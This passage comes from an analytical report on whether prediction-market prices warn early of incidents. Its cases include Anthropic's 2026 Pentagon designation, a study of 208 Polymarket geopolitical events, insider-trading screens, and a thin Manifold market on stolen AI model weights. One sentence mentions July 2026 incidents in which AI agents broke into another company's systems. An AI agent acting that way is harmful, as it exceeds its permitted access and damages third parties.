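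American law gives whistleblowers some protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* considers a California statute the most important for staff at leading AI companies, most of which are based there. The statute forbids employers to punish workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within the company. A few federal laws also provide payment for valuable information. Since 2016, people have had immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

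These protections leave large gaps. The California statute does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI gives the example of an employee who learns that a model can be made to help someone build biological weapons, and whose company releases it anyway. SB 53, a California bill since enacted in revised form, addressed part of this gap. The draft that LawAI examined protected reports of risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, but only if the harm would come about in one of four listed ways. It also protected reports of false or misleading statements by a company about how it manages such risks. Companies can also discourage reports with broad confidentiality agreements. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign one or lose company shares they had already earned.

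For an employee who falls into one of these gaps, an anonymous bet is probably a more dangerous way to raise the alarm than a report, even though it may seem safer. The whistleblower statutes protect reports, and buying shares on Polymarket is not a report. Investigators can trace the payments, as they did in Spagnuolo's case, and the employee could face a fraud charge rather than only a dispute with her employer.

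If an insider buys Yes shares and then takes her company's secrets to the government, the company's lawyers can argue that she did not disclose them solely to report a violation, because she also stood to profit from the news.

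## Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and the recovery of its price

In February 2026 the US government threatened to cut the AI developer Anthropic off from much of its business, and the prices of two contracts on the company's value fell sharply. Within days, one had recovered completely and the other had regained half its loss. An outsider who sees a sudden price change has to decide how much it means, even though the price may return to its earlier level within two days.

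The episode was a political dispute, not a safety incident, and the public learned of it from the officials and the company involved, so it is not a test of whether prediction markets give early warning of safety incidents. It is still relevant because anyone who sets an alarm on a price needs to know how often sudden moves last and why some reverse.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Tech Policy Press' *A timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon dispute* records that on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

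About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and shortly after the deadline Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The government normally reserves that label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

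The prices in the table come from Astral Codex Ten, which gives approximate figures without times of day. Ventuals was a cryptocurrency exchange with a contract on Anthropic's value. The Polymarket contract was on whether that value would reach $500 billion in 2026.

| Date, Washington time | Public event | Value on Ventuals | Chance on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February, before the designation | Trump's order, at about 4 p.m. | about $550 billion | 90% |
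| 27 February, after 5:01 p.m. | Hegseth announces the designation; Anthropic replies later that day | falls to $475 billion | falls to 76% |
| 28 February to 1 March | Claude becomes the most downloaded app | returns to $550 billion | recovers to 83% |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination | no figure | no figure |
| 4 March | The *Financial Times* reports new talks | no figure | no figure |
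| 9 March | Anthropic sues | no figure | no figure |

Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement came too close together to tell from these prices how much of the fall each one caused. Astral Codex Ten dates the recovery to "a day or two" after the designation, which means that weekend, so the new talks and the lawsuit came too late to have caused it.

### What the two contracts measured

Ventuals offered a perpetual future, a contract that tracks the value of something and has no expiry date. DefiLlama's *Ventuals OpenAI Valuation Perp*, a data page on a sister contract, explains that one unit stood for $1 billion of the company's value. A trader who bought one unit at 550 and sold it at 475 lost $75. Traders could also borrow to hold positions worth up to three times their stake. At three times, the same fall lost them about 41% of their stake.

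*Making private markets tradable with Ventuals* (Soon, 2025) explains that a perpetual future has no final payout, so the exchange uses regular payments between traders to keep its price close to an outside reference. When the contract trades above the reference, buyers typically pay sellers, which encourages people to sell. For a listed company, the reference would be the share price. Anthropic was not listed, so Ventuals combined an outside estimate of its value with a recent average of the contract's own price. Traders' opinions therefore affected the reference that was meant to constrain the price. According to DefiLlama (2026), the contract traded about 16% above its reference on 4 June 2026, a gap larger than the whole fall in February.

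Astral Codex Ten expected the contract to settle when Anthropic listed its shares, which would have tested the price against a real valuation. But Ventuals closed in June, before any listing, and paid traders based on the contract's average price over its last 24 hours. BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets* reports that this average implied a value of $1.62 trillion for Anthropic.

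The other contract, Polymarket's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026* (2026), was an ordinary Yes/No contract that opened on 29 January. It pays if Anthropic reaches a value of $500 billion by the end of the year, on a stock exchange or in a private funding round, and the payout is the same however far the value exceeds that threshold. A funding round in February had valued the company at $380 billion, so a price of 90% meant traders were confident of fast growth.

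### Whether the designation had no effect

Polymarket's price of 83% implied a 17% chance that Anthropic would miss the $500 billion mark, compared with 10% before the designation. This suggests that the designation had some effect, although Astral Codex Ten read the recovery on Ventuals as "No effect!" and wrote that Polymarket showed the same thing.

Both prices can be right. Suppose traders had seen a 90% chance that Anthropic would be worth $570 billion and a 10% chance that it would be worth $370 billion, for an average of $550 billion. If the chance of the bad outcome rose to 17% but the value in the good outcome rose to $587 billion, the average would still be $550 billion. In that case, the designation would have made Anthropic's future more uncertain without changing its average value, and only the price of the Polymarket contract would have moved.

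Astral Codex Ten's own account also points to opposing effects that cancelled out. It estimated that even in the best case Anthropic would lose government contracts worth about 5% of its business and a similar amount from military contractors. If the company's value is proportional to its business, losing a tenth of that business would cut its value by $55 billion, so a full recovery requires a similar gain elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the gain came from publicity, since Claude had risen from 120th in the App Store in January to first that weekend, and some business customers said the dispute had won them over.

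The fall may also understate the damage traders expected, because they had known about the deadline for three days. If they had put the chance of a designation at 50%, the price would already have included half the loss, and a further fall of $75 billion would imply a total of $150 billion.

Later events support the judgement that the designation would do little harm, but only some of the reasons behind it. Prediction markets had given the designation a 28% chance of remaining in force. A federal court in California struck down one designation on 27 August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the second as still in force. It covers only work for the Defense Department, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A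 Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a funding round in May had already valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion. The designation's narrow scope therefore seems to have protected the company more than the courts did, though nobody can know what investors would have paid without the dispute.

Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* reproduces the rule of a contract that pays if "the designation" is withdrawn or nullified, including by a final court ruling. After the courts split and only one of the two designations fell, traders who bought the contract had to guess what would count as removal.

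### Overreaction, new information and thin trading

Traders may have overreacted. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped Amazon and Microsoft, which both hold military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it uses to train and run its models. Anthropic could not have remained a leading developer without those computers. A trader who sold because of the post, without considering whether the law allowed such a ban, sold too cheaply. The price would then have recovered as traders thought it through, even if nothing else had happened.

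New information could also explain the recovery. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic argued that a designation could restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Lawyers who commented largely agreed, and the app's new popularity became clear over the weekend. If this news caused the recovery, the fall may have been a reasonable response to what people knew on Friday evening. After the Challenger accident, shares in three of the shuttle contractors similarly fell at once, then recovered most of their losses as suspicion settled on Morton Thiokol.

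The price may instead have fallen and recovered because trading was thin. People had traded only $26,043 on the Polymarket contract by May. On one day in April they traded $966, according to Orrery's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026*. A few hurried sellers could have pushed the price down a long way, and a few bargain hunters could have brought it back up, without most traders changing their minds.

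An accident on Ventuals three months later shows how far a price can move when trading is thin. On 28 May, its contract on the rocket company SpaceX fell from about $2,277 to $1,254 in under half an hour, although nothing had happened to the company. DefiLlama's *The rise of HIP-3 pre-IPO markets, and how to price them*, an article that promotes a supplier of price data, attributes the fall to a data feed that misread a routine share split as a collapse. When a trader has borrowed to buy and the price falls far enough, the exchange closes the position automatically, which pushes the price down further. About 400 traders lost positions this way before the price recovered.

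Thin trading probably did not cause the whole fall in Anthropic's prices, because two separate markets fell after the same announcement. But it could easily explain why one price recovered fully and the other by half. To tell whether prices recovered because traders had overreacted or because they had new information, one would need the time of each trade. If the price rose before Anthropic published its statement and before lawyers commented, overreaction would be more likely.

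### Why a single reversal proves little

A price that reflects all available information will still reverse sometimes. Suppose a contract has fallen to 76 cents, and traders expect a legal opinion the next day that is equally likely to raise the price to 83 cents or lower it to 69. The average is 76, so that is the right price today. If the opinion is favourable, the price will rise to 83 and it will look as if traders had panicked, although they made no mistake.

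Economists write this condition as E(p₁ | information today) = p₀, where p₀ is today's price, p₁ is tomorrow's, and E is the average over everything that could happen. Under this condition, tomorrow's price can be higher or lower, but traders can't predict which. If prices rose on average after every sharp fall, the price after a fall would be too low, and anyone could make money by buying then.

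A researcher can test this by collecting many sharp moves and fitting the line

later change = *a* + *b* × first change.

If prices are sound, *b* is zero. If traders overreact, *b* is negative, and a value of −0.5 means that half of a typical move is later reversed. If they underreact, *b* is positive, because the price keeps moving in the same direction. Polymarket's price fell by 14 points and then rose by 7, which fits a *b* of −0.5 but fits a *b* of zero just as well if prices in such a market often move by 7 points over a weekend for other reasons. With 100 similar falls, random movements of that size would largely cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.7 points in the average recovery. Even an average recovery of 2 points would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

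A fair test has to include every fall above a fixed size, even those followed by further falls, because cases cannot be chosen by how they turned out. The same applies to the forecasts for FTX.

The gap between buying and selling prices can also create false reversals. If buyers pay 84 cents and sellers receive 76, the last recorded price will jump between the two even though nobody has changed their mind. In a master's thesis on shares that had fallen by more than 10%, van Herk (2023) adjusted for this gap and for company size, and found that overreaction was not the main cause of later reversals.

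### Evidence from air crashes and football

*Sentiment and stock prices*, the best-known evidence of overreaction to accidents, studied how the American stock market responded to large air disasters between January 1950 and December 2007. The market lost more than $60 billion in value per disaster on average, although Kaplanski and Levy estimate the actual economic loss at no more than $1 billion. Prices reversed within two days. The effect was larger for small and risky companies.

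This pattern is predictable over many events, which a single recovery like Anthropic's can't show. Kaplanski and Levy attribute it to bad mood and anxiety. Option prices support their explanation, because they showed that investors expected larger swings in share prices after a disaster, but the larger swings did not occur. The finding is still a limited guide to contracts on organisations, because Kaplanski and Levy measured the whole market, most of which has nothing to do with aviation. A contract on an airline's safety ought to respond strongly to a crash.

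Football betting allows a cleaner test, because everyone sees a goal at the same moment and the match soon shows whether the odds were right. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, examined the first goal in 2,017 international and European matches on Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other. They compared the scoring team's implied probability of winning two minutes after the goal with how often such teams won. They measured surprise as the gap between the two teams' chances just before the goal, so a goal by a weak team counted as a large surprise.

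Bettors generally underreacted to goals. After the favourite scored, the price understated its chance of winning. The error shrank as goals became more surprising, and after very surprising goals bettors seemed to overreact. The overreaction was not statistically significant in the simplest test, which included few such goals, though a more complex model also pointed to it. The errors were small. According to CBS News, betting on them earned 2.8% after commission, and prices corrected within minutes.

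Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) studied the same kind of moment on a betting exchange and reached a different conclusion about surprises. When an outsider scored late in a match, bettors underreacted, and the market price understated the outsider's chance of winning. This disagreement matters most for early warning because news of a safety incident would usually be a surprise. If Angelini and colleagues are right, a regulator who assumed that half of every sudden move was panic would be wrong about half the time. Incident reports are much harder to interpret than goals, so traders may take days to correct an error that bettors correct in minutes.

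### The hantavirus contract

A 2026 market on hantavirus had a larger reversal than Anthropic's and far more money in it. In early May there was an outbreak of hantavirus, an infection people usually catch from rodents, on a cruise ship. Traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By 1 June the price had fallen to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

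People had traded about $14 million on the contract by then, more than 500 times the amount on Anthropic's valuation, so thin trading is an unlikely explanation. The passage of time also explains little, because if the risk had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, four weeks without a pandemic would have lowered the price only from 19% to about 17%.

Traders may have overreacted. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher, told Scientific American that the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low", and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggested that anxiety left over from Covid-19 was affecting the trading. But traders were also following case numbers and official updates, and each week without a wider outbreak was good news. Someone who bought at 19% may have been frightened, or may have made a fair bet given what little anyone knew in early May.

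The cause would have made no difference to a health official at first. An alarm set at 15% would have gone off in early May and looked like a false alarm by June.

### Waiting to see whether a move lasts

One way to avoid such false alarms is to respond only when a price has stayed at its new level for a day or two, but waiting shortens the lead time, in some cases to zero.

Suppose a regulator watches contracts on safety incidents at many companies and sees 20 price jumps in a year. Four come from people who know about an incident, and these jumps last. The first public reports follow 6 hours, 30 hours, 4 days and 10 days later. The other 16 jumps are noise, and half of those remaining disappear each day.

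| Wait before responding | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | Lead time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6 hours, 30 hours, 4 days, 10 days |
| One day | 11 | 3 | 27% | 6 hours, 3 days, 9 days |
| Two days | 6 | 2 | 33% | 2 days, 8 days |

Waiting two days removes 12 of the 16 false alarms but also half of the correct ones. In some of the real cases described earlier, the warning would then have come too late. Trading in FTX's token jumped about a day before the exchange stopped withdrawals, and the thirteen new accounts bet on OpenAI's web browser only hours before its launch.

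The assumption that well-founded moves last also does not always hold. When Firstuserhere began betting on the statement about extinction risk, other traders pushed the price back down after each bet, although he was right. A rule that ignored short-lived moves would have discarded those trades. A lasting move does not prove that somebody knows something either, because a price can stay away from its old level for a long time after one trader deliberately moves it.

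The Anthropic episode shows that whether a fall in price looks lasting can depend heavily on the choice of contract. A regulator with a two-day rule would have seen no lasting fall on Ventuals, but the price on Polymarket was still 7 points below its old level, enough to keep a sensitive alarm active.

A regulator can use different waiting times for different responses. She can phone the company or check a related contract when the price first jumps, and save expensive measures for a rise that lasts. The call might also produce better evidence than another day of watching the price.

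### A company's value is a poor measure of its safety

Even an accurate price on Anthropic's value would be a poor measure of how safe its systems are. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk because it kept limits on how the military could use Claude, and the price fell because investors might lose money. If a developer dropped a safety measure to win a large contract, its price might rise.

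Small losses are also hard to detect in the valuation of a large company, as they were in the share prices of companies that disclosed data breaches. An incident that cost Anthropic $1 billion would have lowered a $550 billion valuation by less than 0.2%. The incidents of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, are a more direct test of how valuation prices respond to harm to others.

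The Polymarket contract was also weak because its condition for payment was met in May, when a funding round valued Anthropic above $500 billion. After that, no incident could change the value of a Yes share.

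## 208 unscheduled events on Polymarket

Measuring how often prices give early warning takes many events chosen by a fixed rule, not a single recovery like Anthropic's. Fan and colleagues used Polymarket's complete trading record, which had reached 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets by 25 September 2026. They selected 208 geopolitical events that nobody had publicly scheduled, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and looked up the price before each became news. The 56% recall mentioned earlier, measured one day before the first public report, comes from these events. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, recall was 100%.

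These events are conflicts between states and armed groups, not safety incidents at organisations, but they are the closest thing to a large test of early warning.

### Choosing and dating the events

Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts. They kept those that resolved Yes and could be settled by a single news report, and they merged contracts that depended on the same event, so the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 counts once even though it settled many contracts. They then kept only onsets and turning points whose timing matters to the hour, and removed elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance. This left 256 events.

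To date each event, an AI agent with web access searched twice, independently, for the earliest report that satisfied the contract's rule. A report of a missile launch, for example, does not satisfy a contract that requires missiles to enter Israeli airspace. The two times were within five minutes of each other for only about half of the events. When the searches disagreed, an agent weighed both answers in a third search, and Fan and colleagues checked the times for the first 200 events by hand. They dropped 47 events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's own record, and one whose question asked whether something would not happen. The remaining 208 events had settled 354 contracts. Fan and colleagues also used their dates to work out how 351 related contracts should have resolved, and their answers matched Polymarket's decisions on 345.

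The comparison group is interest-rate decisions by five central banks between May 2024 and September 2026. Traders know the dates in advance, so only the outcomes are uncertain.

### How early prices moved

For each event, Fan and colleagues followed the most heavily traded contract that resolved to Yes because of it. They counted a price of 0.5 or more as a correct prediction, so the share of correct predictions is the recall.

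| Time before the first public report | Recall, geopolitical events | Recall, central-bank decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | no figure |
| One minute | 78% | no figure |

These percentages cover only events whose contract was already trading. One day before the report, 193 events had a trading contract, and prices correctly predicted 109 of them. Seven days before, only 132 did. For the other 76 events, the main contract opened less than a week before the news. Anyone using these prices for early warning would have to count those 76 as missed, which would make recall at seven days about 27%, although a smaller contract may have been open in some cases.

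The newer contracts do not explain why recall rose over the last week. Among the 132 events with older contracts, recall one day before the report was also 56%.

Much of the rise in recall came in the last few hours before the report, which would leave an outsider little time to act. In 157 of 353 contracts, the price had settled near certainty before the dated report, typically by about three hours. If the searches missed the true first report by that long, some of the apparent foresight may have been prices following the news. For the 126 events whose searches agreed to within six minutes, recall rose less steeply, from 67% six hours before the report to 75% one minute before.

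### Talks, strikes and ceasefires

Prices varied widely by kind of event. One day before the report, the median price was 0.97 for 61 talks, meetings and calls, and 0.76 for 18 sanctions and other diplomatic measures. It was 0.32 for 49 military strikes and 22 ceasefires. Fan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that diplomats have to arrange meetings with the other side and often mention them in public, whereas attackers benefit from surprise.

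Contracts on talks might also have had more trading or later deadlines than those on strikes. Fan and colleagues allowed for this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Contracts on talks still traded 37 cents higher than those on strikes, with a 95% interval of 24 to 48 cents. The amount of trading made no clear difference. This gives some reason to doubt that more money would bring earlier warnings, but all these contracts concerned widely followed conflicts, and the finding may not extend to markets with hardly any traders.

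A price of 0.32 can still be useful. A regulator who acted at 0.30 would have had a day's notice of at least half of the strikes and ceasefires, but also more false alarms.

### The deadlines on the Iran strike

Polymarket listed contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by each of 63 deadlines between 11 January and 31 December 2026. They formed a deadline ladder, like the three Manifold contracts on the statement about extinction risk. A strike by the end of February is also a strike by the end of March, so a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. On 21 February, a week before the strike, three of the prices were as follows.

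| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike by then, if one comes by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 | 27% |
| 31 March | 0.63 | 84% |
| 31 December | 0.75 | 100% |

Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that week. The February contract alone would have suggested that they thought it unlikely. If the risk was constant between one deadline and the next, the ladder's prices imply a daily chance of a strike of about 3% until the end of February, 2.5% in March and just over 0.1% for the rest of the year.

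On that day, 25 of the contracts were trading. Of these, 18 later resolved to Yes because of the strike, but only eight of the 18 were trading above 0.5, and all eight had deadlines at the end of March or later. Whether a reader saw a warning of the strike therefore depended on which contract they checked.

Traders had earlier expected the strike sooner than it came. On 14 January the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 0.78, and it resolved No. On 30 January the contract for 28 February traded near 0.60. By the day before the strike it had fallen to 0.07, so an official who relied on the price would have been least alert just before the attack.

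The other events follow the same pattern. One day before the report, the median price was 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day after the event, and 0.78 for contracts with at least 90 days left. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found something similar in 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Early in trading, contracts on an attack on a single day cost 10 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those covering up to a week and 43 cents for those covering longer periods. A person who knows the day of an attack makes the most money on the single-day contract, which an outsider is most likely to dismiss.

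Contracts with near deadlines also produced warnings that came too early. On the ladders of the dated events, 180 contracts expired worthless in the 90 days before the event, and 35 of these had closed at 0.5 or higher on at least one day. Those 35 count as false alarms if each contract is scored separately, even though the event happened within three months of their expiry.

### Whether and when

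Fan and colleagues measured how much of the information in a ladder concerns whether an event will happen and how much concerns its date. They read the prices on one day as a single forecast:

F(d) = π × G(d)

F(d) is the chance that the event happens by date *d*. The price of the last deadline, π, is the chance that it happens within the ladder, and G(d) is the chance that it happens by *d* if it happens within the ladder, so F(d) is π times G(d). In the Iran example, π was 0.75 and G was 0.27 for 28 February. Fan and colleagues scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into one part for whether the event happens and one for when.

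The forecast of whether the event will happen is informative only if it beats the base rate in other conflicts. The forecast of when it will happen must beat one with the same π that spreads the risk evenly over the remaining days. On 21 February, an even spread would have given about a 4% chance that a strike, if it came, would come in the first week. The ladder gave 27%, so on that day traders knew something about the date.

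On most days the prices held much less information. Fan and colleagues had 282 usable ladders, covering 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day). They measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Per ladder-day, prices held 0.25 bits about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up about one eighth of the total. The timing estimate is also uncertain. The ladders come from only 45 separate conflicts, and the estimate's interval includes zero.

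Almost all the timing information (96%) came from days when traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance. When they gave it less than 20%, the prices predicted its date less accurately than spreading the probability evenly across the possible dates would have. This matters for safety contracts because a rare incident would normally be priced well below 20%.

For 50 events, the ladder had at least two deadlines still open the day before the report. Fan and colleagues used the prices to estimate a date for each event, taking the first deadline that traded at 0.5 or more. This date fell a median of 18 days after the event in 42 cases, and in the other eight no deadline reached 0.5. Some of the gap is due to the spacing of the deadlines, since a ladder of month-end contracts cannot give a date such as the third of the month.

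### How often a warning was right

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so Fan and colleagues also tested warnings that an event would happen within the next seven days. The event happened within seven days for 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days, a base rate of 3.9%.

The paper compared two ways of reading the prices. A casual reader would look at the contract with the first deadline at least seven days away. Suppose that contract has three weeks to run and trades at 0.50. That price is too high as an estimate for the coming week, because much of the risk lies in the other two weeks. If the daily risk is constant, the chance for the coming week is about 21%. The second method corrects for this by using the whole ladder of deadlines.

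| Reading and threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract, at least 0.5 | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Whole ladder, at least 0.5 | 18.8% | 44.5% |
| Single contract, set to catch half of the cases | 50% | 21.1% |
| Whole ladder, set to catch half of the cases | 50% | 26.5% |

The whole ladder gave better warnings, and a machine-learning model trained on other conflicts did no better. But when the ladder caught half of the cases, nearly three in four of its warnings were false.

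The last row implies a false-alarm rate of about 5.7%. Half of 494 is 247 correct warnings. If these were 26.5% of all warnings, there were about 932 warnings, of which about 685 were false. The false-alarm rate is 685 divided by 12,079, the number of ladder-days on which no event followed within a week. It is close to the 5% assumed earlier for an analyst who watched 3,000 listed companies for data breaches.

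The same alarm would do much worse with rarer events. The next table illustrates this by applying the same recall of 50% and false-alarm rate of 5.7% to 10,000 ladder-days at different base rates. Only the first base rate comes from Polymarket.

| Base rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 196 | 545 | 26.5% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 564 | about 4% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 566 | about 1% |

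At a base rate of 0.5%, about 24 of every 25 warnings would be false. Each warning would still raise the probability of an event roughly eightfold.

The illustration may be too pessimistic about false alarms. Many of those on Polymarket probably came from tense periods when an attack was a real possibility, and contracts on a quiet organisation might cross the threshold less often. A warning eight days before an event also counts as false here, although a regulator might find it useful. But the illustration may be too optimistic in assuming that the alarm would still catch half of the cases. Prices gave much less warning of strikes than of talks, and an accident is likely to be at least as surprising as a strike.

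### Accounts that traded before the news

A price can be a poor warning even when a few traders know what is coming. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) looked for such traders in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scored each account's bets in each market on five signs of inside knowledge: whether they were large compared with other traders' bets, large compared with the account's other bets, profitable, placed shortly before the event, and all on one side. The screen flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated unusual profit of about $143 million.

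In the hours before the strike on Iran, six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the contract for 28 February. One of them, called Magamyman, made about $553,000. It placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17 cents, up from 7 cents the day before. An alarm set at 20 cents would not yet have gone off, and one that went off at that moment would have given little more than an hour's notice.

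Because profit is one of the screen's five signs, the high win rate is partly built in. Nobody can apply the full screen while a market is open, since the profit is not yet known. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts stresses that the screen is only statistical. He adds that many of the informed trades concerned elections, where some traders had built detailed county-by-county models. Such traders know more than the public without having received leaked information.

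The evidence of leaks is stronger for military contracts. Large long-shot bets on them won more than half the time, whereas the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that only 14% of such bets won across Polymarket. In the twelve hours before military markets closed, more long-shot bets backed the winning side than the losing side. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Collective later identified 152 accounts that had made $8 million on these markets.

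Fan and colleagues tested whether anyone could have used such trades to forecast an event. They first removed wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged. They then split each account's profit into a part earned by predicting that the event would happen and a part earned by predicting when. For example, a trader who bought 100 shares in the 28 February contract at 20 cents on 21 February would have made $80. The December contract stood at 75 cents, so traders already expected a strike, and only about $7 of her profit would have come from being right that one would happen. The other $73 would have come from being right about the date.

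A small group of accounts does seem to be good at timing bets. Fan and colleagues estimate that 1.4 to 3.8% of the 13,241 accounts with timing bets on at least five ladders have real skill, as do 7 to 11% of those active on at least ten. The skill also lasts, since 22.5% of the accounts picked for their timing profits on the earlier half of the ladders did significantly well on the later half, compared with 9% of the others.

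Fan and colleagues found that data on which accounts were buying did not improve forecasts of whether an event would come within three days. They made one forecast from current prices alone and another that added the previous day's buying by new accounts, very large accounts, skilled accounts and everyone else. The forecast from prices alone ranked a day shortly before an event above an ordinary day 93.5% of the time. Adding the trades lowered this to 92.3%.

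This does not contradict Mitts and Ofir. They find bets that have already paid off, whereas someone watching an open market also sees similar bets that will lose. An insider's purchases raise the price, and traders who copy them raise it further, so the current price may already reflect the insider's knowledge. Fan and colleagues read the ladders once a day, at midnight UTC, so their test could easily miss an account that began buying 71 minutes before the news. A few leaked strikes would also hardly show up in an average over hundreds of ladders.

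A regulator who wants warnings days ahead would therefore gain little by tracking suspicious accounts as well as the price. Tracking those accounts hour by hour might help more, but it would give less warning.

### Price moves completed before the event

A different way to measure early warning is to ask how much of a contract's total price move took place before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an Information Leakage Score for this:

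score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opens at 0.20, reaches 0.60 just before the news and resolves Yes, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, because half of the move had happened by then. A negative score means the price moved away from the eventual outcome before the news.

Deadlines complicate the score, because the price of a contract should fall as time passes without the event. Suppose a 30-day contract opens at 0.50 and the daily risk is constant. After 15 uneventful days, the fair price is 0.29. If the event then happens, the score is −0.41, although traders priced the contract correctly. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, therefore also calculates a version of the score that subtracts this expected fall.

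Nechepurenko tried to apply the score to 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate subjects but could do so for only 88. His automatic classifier discarded more than 80% of the contracts because it could not identify what kind of event would settle them. It discarded the contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February, for example, because "strikes" might cover attacks by proxies, cyber operations or covert action. Fan and colleagues could date that event because they worked from the contract's full rule. Only 12 of the 88 scores stayed roughly the same when Nechepurenko measured the price a few hours earlier.

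He divided the 88 contracts into six groups by subject and period. The median score was negative in every group, ranging from −0.88 to −0.16. After he allowed for the passage of time, the score for formal regulatory decisions since November 2024 rose from −0.21 to almost zero, but the score for scheduled regulatory announcements stayed at about −0.8. So in a typical contract in this sample, the price had not started moving towards the outcome before the event. The sample is far too small and oddly selected to outweigh Fan and colleagues' larger one.

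About 1,700 of the candidate contracts concerned corporate disclosures, the subject closest to safety incidents at organisations. Only about six of these from the period since November 2024 produced a score, and Nechepurenko pooled them with military contracts, so he reports no separate figure for companies.

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines in detail one contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. The contract opened at 25 cents on 18 March. Its price was 33.5 cents just before American forces entered the country during a rescue operation on 3 April, which gives a score of 0.11, and it had not moved in the previous two hours. Traders then decided that a rescue did not count as entering Iran. By 8 April, five days after the entry, the price had fallen to 0.2 cents, so someone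 relying on it would have been most confident then that US forces had not entered. The contract resolved Yes on 9 April.

### From conflicts to organisations

Even for conflicts, the 56% recall is probably an overestimate. The sample includes only events on which someone had already written a contract, which usually means people were talking about the possibility. Fan and colleagues also left out events that no single report could settle, which are likely to include some of the least clear ones.

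An accident at an organisation should be harder to foresee than a military strike, since nobody plans it.

Concealment, by contrast, can give insiders more time to trade. News of a strike usually gets out within hours, so an insider who wants to profit has to trade beforehand. Equifax's breach stayed secret for weeks after its discovery, and prices on a contract about a breach like that would have had far longer to react than prices on the Iran contracts did. The 208 events provide no evidence of how prices behave during a long period of secrecy after the harm.

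## How little money moves a thin market

The 208 events came from conflicts that people all over the world were watching. Contracts on safety incidents at AI developers attract far less attention. One example is Manifold's contract on whether a major AI developer will announce before 2027 that hackers have stolen the weights of one of its models. By May 2026, after two and a half years, 36 traders had traded about 1,800 units of play money on it. A single 78-unit order moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. At the price Manifold charged in early 2024, 100 units to the dollar, that order cost 78 cents.

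A stranger could change this price with a small amount of money. How much that matters to anyone using the price as a warning depends on whether other traders would notice and change it back.

### The contract on stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The contract pays if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it has suffered a cyberattack since the contract opened and believes the attackers stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. If a developer's weights are stolen but it says nothing until 2027, the contract resolves No.

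This makes the contract's price shortly after the order, 41%, hard to believe. If traders expected developers to disclose half of all such thefts in time, 41% would imply an 82% chance of a theft. A similar contract, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, resolves yes only if a government names the culprit, or if the victim or a large security firm does so with corroboration, so its price depends partly on diplomacy.

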